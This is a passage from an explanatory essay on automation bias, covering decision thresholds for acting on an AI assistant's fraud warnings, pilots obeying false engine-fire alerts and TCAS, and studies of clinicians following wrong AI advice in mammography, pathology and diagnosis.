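Here β* is the minimum strength of evidence Marta should require from whatever else she notices, such as an odd sender or a payment she doesn't recognise. Strength is the probability of seeing that evidence if there was a break-in, divided by its probability if there wasn't. For the 5-hour freeze, β* is about 2.1, so she should act only if the evidence is at least twice as likely under a break-in. For the 1-hour password change, it is 0.33, so she should act unless the evidence points about three to one the other way.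 With Marta's d′ of 1.8, these thresholds correspond to a c of about 0.4 for the freeze and −0.6 for the password change, so she should be more sceptical when deciding on the freeze.

An AI's advice can shift c without improving d′. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they judged whether a theme was present among sixteen words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received its recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, with a c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so fraud investigators may not behave the same way.

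Changing how willing people are to follow advice can still help when they start out too willing or too reluctant, even if they get no better at spotting bad advice. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right in about 62% of the cases where it disagreed with a person's first judgment. People often kept their own answers, so they ended up right in only about 52% of those cases. Always switching to the AI's answer would have gained them about ten percentage points. But they would also have accepted every wrong answer, which might be a bad policy if wrong answers did much more harm than right ones did good.

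It is better to help users tell true warnings from false ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one, if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose Marta's assistant sent the same warnings as before but marked 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones as "high confidence". About 56% of the marked warnings would be true, compared with 3% of the rest. If she froze the account for the marked warnings and ignored the others, she would lose an average of 1.5 hours per warning instead of 2.7.

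### Is it complacent not to check?

Most weeks, Marta gets no warning and has to decide whether to check the account anyway. On the figures above, the chance of a break-in during a week without a warning is about 0.035%. If checking would let her prevent the 20-hour loss with the 1-hour password change, it is worth 0.00035 × 19 hours, or about 24 seconds of her time. Reading her statement takes longer than that, so doing it every week for this reason alone would waste time.

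Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a broader version of this argument in 2000. An operator watching several instruments has to divide her attention, and it can be rational to look only rarely at one that almost never fails. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was complacent. They objected, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design.

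Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to compare the person's checking with a stated optimum instead. By that standard, she is complacent if she checks less often than the optimum, even if nothing goes wrong, but not if she checks as often as she should and still misses a failure. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported this argument in their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, but they also counted an observable effect on performance, such as a missed failure, as part of complacency.

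Marta should still check her statements sometimes. If she checked once a year and could still prevent the full loss from any break-in the assistant had missed, the check would be worth about 20 minutes of her time, more than enough to justify reading a statement. A thief may do more damage with every month that passes, so she should probably check more often than that. She could skip a week without being complacent, though there is a good case that never checking would be.

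How much weight a warning should get depends on how the researcher defines the optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a cost function to score how people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best pattern of checking didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in Marta's case a more reliable assistant justifies fewer checks. When the researchers applied the model to older data, they found that people using automation whose reliability stayed constant had monitored it inefficiently but improved over time. They concluded that complacency was a poor explanation for the failures these people missed, though a different cost function might have led to a different conclusion.

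The 24-second figure leaves out another reason to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as AI agents make fewer mistakes, users' checks become less useful for catching errors and more useful for keeping their trust at the right level. Marta's calculation takes the assistant's miss rate as given, but if its access to her mail expired without her knowing, she would get no warnings, just as in a week when nothing was wrong. The chance of a break-in during a week without warnings would then be 0.5%, and a weekly check would be worth nearly six minutes of her time.

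## How often do pilots act on false warnings, and why?

Pilots can check many warnings far more quickly than Marta can. The instruments they need to check an alarm are usually on the panel in front of them, and they have practised what to do in an emergency. Yet most pilots in the best-known experiments followed a false warning, which suggests that having a quick and easy check available is not enough to prevent harmful deference.

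### Shutting down the engine

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani published the engine-fire study mentioned earlier. Some of the pilots used a paper checklist, and others used the electronic one, which read the aircraft's sensors itself and advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75% of those with the electronic checklist shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one.

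A quarter of the pilots in the paper group made the mistake without any automated advice, which shows how confusing the situation was. So the advice accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

In 1998, Mosier and colleagues tested how 25 professional pilots, all used to computerised cockpits, responded to a false warning on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five other indicators besides the alerting display. In flight, the display showed an engine fire, but none of the other indicators did. Every pilot shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

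67% of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. Mosier and colleagues called this phantom memory. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) suggests that experience can make this mistake more likely. Experienced pilots know which readings go together in an engine fire, so they may see the readings they expect, or later remember seeing them, when they weren't there. If so, a person who says she checked a warning before acting on it may sincerely believe that and be wrong.

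### What one event can show

Each pilot received the false fire warning only once, so the experiment measures how many pilots follow one convincing false warning, not how many false warnings a pilot follows over a career. The sample was also small. Even a result of 25 out of 25 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

The pilots also had some reason to believe the message. Engine fires are very rare on real flights, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they probably thought a fire was much more likely than they would have on an ordinary flight. An airliner can also keep flying with one engine shut down, while a fire may destroy the plane. By the rule from the previous section, that difference can justify acting on a warning that is probably false.

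The pilots' questionnaire answers count against this defence. They said that shutting down an engine on the message alone was the more dangerous choice, and they did it anyway. They may have been reciting the official procedure, but the phantom memories suggest that many of them felt they had needed more evidence and believed they had found it.

The pilots' responses to a single false warning also can't show whether they judged poorly or were generally ready to act. To find out, researchers would need to compare these responses with the pilots' responses to true fire warnings.

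### Students with reliable gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment, the simulated flying task described earlier, fills some of these gaps because it had several false directives and a comparison group. Students with a fallible aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, even though they had reliable gauges.

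In Skitka's report to NASA, 46% of the students followed five or six of the six wrong directives and only one followed none, so a few careless people did not produce that average. But the students were earning course credit and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. Pilots might do better with a gauge they had used for years, or worse if they had learned from long experience that the aid was nearly always right.

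### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

The simplest explanation is that following an aid saves effort. Skitka and her co-authors wrote, in a passage quoted by Aviation Today, that "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." Their experiment gives this only limited support. Students with the aid found the work just as hard as students without it did, and said they tried just as hard. They were also no better at the tracking task, which took most of their attention. If they saved effort by not watching the gauges, it isn't clear what they used it for.

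*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides better evidence. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, and an automated aid diagnosed each fault. To check a diagnosis, the students had to open two to four readings, and for the most complicated faults they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. They completed about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. So people do check less when checking is more work, but these students still did most of the checks.

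A second explanation is that people tend to obey those they think know better, and Skitka suggested that they may see a computer that way. Her students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so their deference can't simply have come from overestimating it. They may have felt that they needed a justification to contradict the aid but not to obey it. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may blame his own confusion before he suspects the machine. Neither study varied how authoritative the aid seemed, so this explanation remains plausible but not directly tested.

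People also make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If an aid seems like a member of the team, its user may feel less responsible for the gauges. In her own study, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was fairly strong, at 0.66. In a later experiment, adding a second person didn't help, but explaining these errors to people beforehand reduced commission errors.

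One weakness of the correlation is that the students answered the questions at the end. A student who had just followed six wrong directives might explain what she had done by saying that the aid was responsible. The students' estimates of the aid's mistakes raise a similar problem. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong directives tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), but they may have thought so because they had caught it being wrong. Skitka describes this result the other way round, with the fewest errors among those who thought the aid most reliable, but that doesn't fit the measure she used.

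### How attention drifts away

According to the attention account in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people make the error because they stop paying attention to the evidence, partly to save effort and partly because responsibility is shared.

Manzey and colleagues describe how this could develop. A person begins by checking the aid's advice carefully. After many checks find no mistakes, she trusts the aid more and checks less carefully. Nothing bad happens, because the aid is usually right, so checking less seems to have been a good decision. The more reliable the aid is, the longer this continues before a mistake interrupts it.

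Checking less can be sensible. In the space-capsule experiment, the students kept opening nearly all the essential readings but gradually stopped opening those that were useful but not essential. While the aid was right, they diagnosed almost 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for students who worked without it.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult to diagnose. It made no significant difference whether the aid only gave a diagnosis, recommended a repair as well, or offered to carry out the repair.

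### Three ways to miss a contradiction

Most cockpit experiments can't show why someone followed bad advice, because a pilot may glance at a gauge without leaving a record. In the capsule simulation, each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so Manzey and colleagues could see which readings each student had looked at.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the readings that would have let them recognize the aid's mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

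The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what had happened. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Skipped a necessary check | 7 | 6 |
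| Made every check but could not correctly report what it showed | Not asked | 4 |
| Made every check, knew of the conflict and accepted anyway | Not asked | 1 |

The four students in the middle group had looked at the information without taking it in. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Their errors closely resemble the pilots' phantom memories, except that here the computer's log shows that the students opened the reading. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation, since only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering.

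Only one student knowingly set the contrary evidence aside, and he couldn't give a clear reason. This strong form of automation bias seems to be the rarest of the three, but with only one case out of 11, the true share could be as high as about 40%.

These differences affect what would help Marta. If she never opens the bank's app, a button that takes her to the right page might be enough. If she opens it but skims the payments without taking anything in, the button won't help, and she will be more confident because she has "checked". If she sees that nothing is wrong but trusts the assistant more, she needs a reason to believe the app.

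The rate of harmful deference varied across experiments. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 43% accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment and 20% in the second. Manzey and colleagues review earlier studies with the same kind of task, which found rates from 21% to 75%.

In all these cases, the alarm was right that something in the capsule had broken, and the aid was wrong only about the cause. Real pilots face a similar problem. Burian, in a NASA paper on emergency checklists, describes crews who see a low oil pressure message and start the checklist for low oil pressure, when the pressure has dropped because the engine has stopped. Instructors have often seen this in simulator training. The crew confirms that the message is accurate but still follows the wrong procedure. Marta could make the same mistake if her bank confirmed a strange sign-in and she took that as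 confirmation of everything else in the assistant's message.

### When pilots should obey

Pilots learn to follow one kind of automated instruction without checking it first. It comes from the collision-avoidance system on airliners, usually called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio signals. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first announces the traffic so that the crew can prepare. If the danger grows, it gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", typically less than half a minute before the two aircraft would pass. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

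Pilots who obey a TCAS instruction at once are deferring to it fully, and they have good reasons to. They have only seconds to act, and at night it is hard to judge another aircraft's height and course through the window. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, whereas hesitating could kill everyone on board. Unlike most warning systems, TCAS also coordinates its instructions between aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite of the instruction may steer into the path of a crew that is correctly following its own.

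This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed this late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. The planes collided less than a minute after he first gave it, killing all 71 people on board.

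The Tupolev's crew did defer, but to the controller rather than to TCAS, so this was not simply a case of too little trust in automation. Both sources seemed entitled to give orders, and the controller's instruction came first. German accident investigators found that the rules about which one to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

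The engine-fire studies don't support a general rule that pilots should distrust automated warnings, or that a second opinion always makes pilots safer. At Überlingen, the second opinion was worse than the automated warning. A crew can't work out which source is better in the few seconds before a collision, so someone has to decide in advance which one crews should follow.

### What carries over to assistants

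An assistant's warnings do not warrant the obedience that pilots give to TCAS. TCAS does one narrow job, and engineers can test it on thousands of simulated encounters before anyone relies on it. It also uses a small set of fixed phrases, which pilots practise responding to. An assistant handles anything from bank notices to medical results, and may word the same warning differently each time. Its maker may also replace the underlying model without Marta noticing, so her past experience could become a poor guide to how often it is right.

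Training is another difference. The pilots in the 1998 study knew five other signs of an engine fire. Marta has probably never learned the other signs of a break-in, such as a new device on the account or a changed phone number, so even if she were as careful as a pilot, she might not know what to check.

Cockpits also have redundant instruments, some fed by separate sensors, and a pilot can often compare them at a glance. Marta has to leave the conversation to find a second source. If she asks the assistant to check the account, the answer comes from the same program, and any mistake it made the first time may affect this answer too.

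The capsule students could at least open the raw readings. Mosier points out that modern cockpit displays often show pilots only what a designer considered necessary, which can hide the data they need to notice an inconsistency. A one-line message from an assistant shows even less, and can leave Marta with nothing to compare it with unless she finds the bank's original email.

Pilots also have help with this problem. Airlines train their crews and write procedures for them, and official investigators look into serious accidents. Marta has only her own habits and whatever safeguards the assistant's maker has built in. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looks for the causes of automation bias in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user.

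The attention account probably does carry over, since it depends on little more than a long run of correct advice and checks that find nothing. If Marta's assistant is right for months, she may stop checking, or look at the app without taking it in. The effect of time pressure probably carries over too. Mosier describes an experiment in which pilots who met conflicting information usually took longer and checked more. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate, and conflicting information made the effect of time pressure worse. Time pressure in a cockpit usually comes from the situation, but an assistant can create it by telling someone to act "at once".

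The 100% from the engine-fire study is still not a forecast of what Marta will do. Without a pilot's training or instruments, she may find it harder to see that a warning is false. But pilots rehearse engine shutdowns until they are almost automatic, and a false fire message sets off that response. Marta has never had to move her savings in an emergency, so she may well hesitate long enough to ring the bank.

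## How often do clinicians follow wrong computer advice?

Each pilot in the engine-fire experiments received only one false warning, but a radiologist in a medical study may judge sixty cases in a session. The researchers know which cases contain disease, so they can count how often clinicians follow wrong advice from the computer. The rate ranges from about one wrong suggestion in ten to most of them, depending on what kind of mistake the computer makes, how often it makes one, and who is using it.

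### Cancers without a mark

Some programs mark possible cancers on mammograms, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied one such program, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Earlier evaluations had found that it marked around 90% of cancers, but it also put about two marks on the average case, so most of its marks were false alarms.

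A British trial with 50 readers found that the program made no overall difference. Alberdi later told AuntMinnieEurope, in *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, that the program had helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The trial included too few cancers that the program had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of films from 60 women. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those cancers, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing.

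Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these films with the program's marks and found surprisingly few cancers. To learn whether the films were simply too difficult, the researchers showed them without marks to 19 other readers.

| Films | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
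| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The false marks on healthy women's films did no measurable harm. The missing marks did harm because readers took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was wrong, which is a failure of reliance in Meyer's narrow sense.

They had some reason to, because an unmarked case in the earlier trial had roughly a 15% chance of being a cancer. Each set of 60 women in that trial included one or two with an unmarked cancer and six to eleven with neither cancer nor marks. In the new set, the chance was 33%, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers this. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

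Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. She may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or she may see something odd and decide it must be harmless because the program hasn't marked it. Overall, the readers with the aid recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer. Based on average rates, they were slightly worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue (a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the readers without the aid) and considerably more reluctant to recall anyone (a c of 0.6, compared with 0.3).

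The researchers could not randomly assign people to the two groups because they planned the comparison only after seeing the first results. But the group with the aid included twelve radiologists and the other group only six, so a lack of qualified readers is unlikely to explain the aided group's lower figure. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding them raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the aid and 54% without it, a gap nearly as large as before.

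A 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested the same ten mammogram readers twice, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool falsely marked, correct decisions rose from 21% to 39%.

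That increase is odd, since false marks should make readers more suspicious. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers. In one healthy woman's case, where the tool's marks scored 10 and 35, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool.

Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, their eyes paused 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each pause was slightly shorter. These changes are small compared with a 32-point drop in detection, so the readers probably hadn't just stopped looking. Some may have seen the cancer and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected, or looked at it without taking it in, as some students did in the space-capsule experiment.

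### A wrong rating after ten right ones

Computer programs can suggest conclusions to radiologists as well as mark where to look. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

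When the computer's suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

Inexperienced readers were also much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. This seems to contradict Alberdi's result for false marks, but his readers knew the program marked nearly everything, while Dratsch's had just seen the AI get ten out of ten right. Dratsch's AI also gave a specific answer, which people seem to follow more readily.

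The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but didn't compare either with no advice, so it can't show how many of the mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Some wrong ratings may also have been only one category off, which wouldn't always change the patient's care.

In this study, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which is a very high share. If inexperienced readers always behaved as they did here, they would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. But their behaviour would probably change. They might follow a more reliable AI even more readily when it was wrong, and they would soon stop trusting one that was wrong 30% of the time.

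### More cancers found in Sweden

Experiments like these include many computer mistakes so that researchers can study them. Finding out whether an aid does more good than harm requires testing it on ordinary patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results came out in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two people read every mammogram.

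*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews results in which screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI support also reduced the staff's reading by 44%.

These percentages compare the cancers that screening found with interval cancers, which appeared before the next round. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

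MASAI doesn't refute the experiments on missed cancers. Some Swedish readers may well have overlooked a cancer because the AI gave it a low score. The trial compared whole screening systems, so it shows that any such losses were smaller than the gains, but not how large the losses were.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI support for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, the researchers judged that the pathologist had lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the AI's mistake. That is 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all readings. Even a clinician who is quite vulnerable to wrong advice can therefore do better with an accurate aid.

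### Diagnoses from language models

Language models can suggest and explain a complete diagnosis, but doctors don't always make good use of the help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' reasoning about written cases. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

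*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the opposite problem, following wrong advice, in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians were offered the original recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

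The physicians offered the flawed version scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group's first-choice accuracy was about 29 points lower on the three cases with errors.

But nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT. Some physicians would have got these cases wrong on their own, and the errors only deprived them of correct advice that the other group received. The 29 points therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. An AI that was wrong half the time would also be unusually inaccurate.

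Doctors in training were just as vulnerable in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each report had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a false one, typically about 41 percentage points away. Half of the estimates in the study were false.

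Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45% of cases with a false one. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The false estimates hardly affected residents in their last two years, who were right in 91% of all cases with a sensible estimate and 89% with a false one. Median confidence in the false estimates was 3 out of 5 among the junior residents and 1 among the senior ones.

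Each group had only ten residents, so a few careless people could have changed the results. The residents also read descriptions instead of images, and the correct answers came from two radiologists' opinions because the patients were fictional. Like the Pakistani trial, the study had no group without AI.

### Sharing the computer's mistakes

When a doctor and a computer give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the computer or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate these two explanations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it produced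 suggestions that the doctors couldn't see.

In 51 consultations, doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong. They gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of these. That figure overstates how much they deferred, because doctors also matched the wrong suggestion in 40% of cases when it was hidden, having been misled by the patients' symptoms too. The rate was about 17 percentage points higher when the suggestion was visible, and this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 37).

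When the suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 82% of cases if they could see it and 64% if they couldn't, a difference of 18 points. The assistant therefore seems to have influenced doctors about equally whether it was right or wrong. They benefited overall because it was right nearly two-thirds of the time. The share of consultations in which doctors listed the correct diagnosis in their top three rose from 62% to 75%, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases.

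The researchers chose difficult cases and didn't let the doctors without the assistant look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Researchers can also identify deference by asking clinicians for an answer before showing them the computer's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After giving an answer, the physicians saw one from a language model, with links to medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

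Physicians who were right gave up their answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Those who were wrong switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well physicians distinguished right advice from wrong, of about 0.7. That is poor, though better than the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' data.

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The source may have persuaded them, or they may have already found the answer convincing and then read the source generously. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't vary the sources at random. Either way, the physicians got it wrong after reading the evidence, so simply telling them to check the source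 wouldn't have prevented the error.

Other kinds of explanation may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Partly following the advice

Clinicians don't always accept or reject advice outright. If the advice is a number, they can move part of the way towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring when the number influences people more than it should. A simple model is

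F = (1 − w)I + wA,

where I is the clinician's first estimate, A is the computer's, F is the final estimate and w is the weight the clinician gives to the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 28 pathology experts followed wrong computer advice when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an image-recognition program. These estimates were the program's real output, which was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

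The experts gave the program's estimate almost as much weight as their own. That can be sensible, since averaging two independent estimates often cancels out some of the error. But it can also cause a mistake that wouldn't look like deference. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose an expert correctly puts a sample at 20%, the program gives an estimate of 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has rejected the program's figure, but it has still led her to conclude wrongly that the sample has enough tumour cells for the test.

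On average, the experts' estimates came closer to the true percentages with the program's help. But in about 7% of all assisted estimates, they moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. These rates are lower than the others partly because they are shares of all decisions, including those where the advice was right, and so don't measure how often people follow a wrong suggestion when they get one.

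The program may not have caused all of the 7%. Experts often change their answers when they judge the same case twice. In the earlier British mammography trial, readers changed about 28% of their decisions between a reading with the aid and one without it. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates without the program, so they couldn't subtract these ordinary changes of mind.

### What doctors wrote in a real clinic

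Participants in an experiment may be less careful than they would be with real patients. The best evidence that practising doctors don't simply copy AI comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients first described their symptoms to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist that included possible diagnoses and tests.

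The researchers then tried to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot, but did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in what the specialists wrote about history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If the specialists had been pasting in the chatbot's conclusions, the notes for patients who used it would probably have differed detectably from the rest.

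This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence of how doctors respond to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 67% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist hadn't written one down. Such high agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right or that specialists sometimes accepted its diagnosis. A few cases of harmful deference among hundreds of sets of notes would also be hard to detect.

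The specialists spent about 15 seconds examining each report, then just over three minutes with the patient, compared with nearly four and a half minutes for patients who hadn't used the chatbot. They presumably saved some of that time by not asking the same questions again. It is unknown whether they also saved time by looking less hard for other explanations.

### Who is most easily misled?

Inexperienced clinicians generally follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones. Dratsch's and Dusunceli Atman's results show this, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the program. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for junior doctors and for doctors working outside their specialty. But even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated fewer than half of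 the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Experienced clinicians may also resist wrong advice because they ignore most advice. The senior residents in the breast-imaging simulation did about as well with false estimates as with sensible ones, so the sensible ones may not have helped them.

Using AI may also weaken the judgment that doctors need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After doctors began using AI routinely, the share of examinations done without AI in which they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop.

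An aid has more chance to help in difficult cases. In the Spanish consultations, the assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest. The weakest doctors gained 35 points, while the strongest had no measurable gain. These differences are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked cases and doctors by how well the doctors had done without the assistant. A case that three doctors happened to get wrong would count as hard, but doctors would tend to do better on it the next time even without the assistant.

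Difficult cases, where doctors often need help most, also make bad advice harder to recognize. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinicians defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which fits the small decline in checking that Manzey and colleagues found for complicated faults.

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts gave the program's estimates more weight, but they didn't replace correct judgments with wrong ones more often. When they did make that mistake, their answers were further off than without the limit. Results from earlier studies are mixed on whether hurried people rely more or less on automation.

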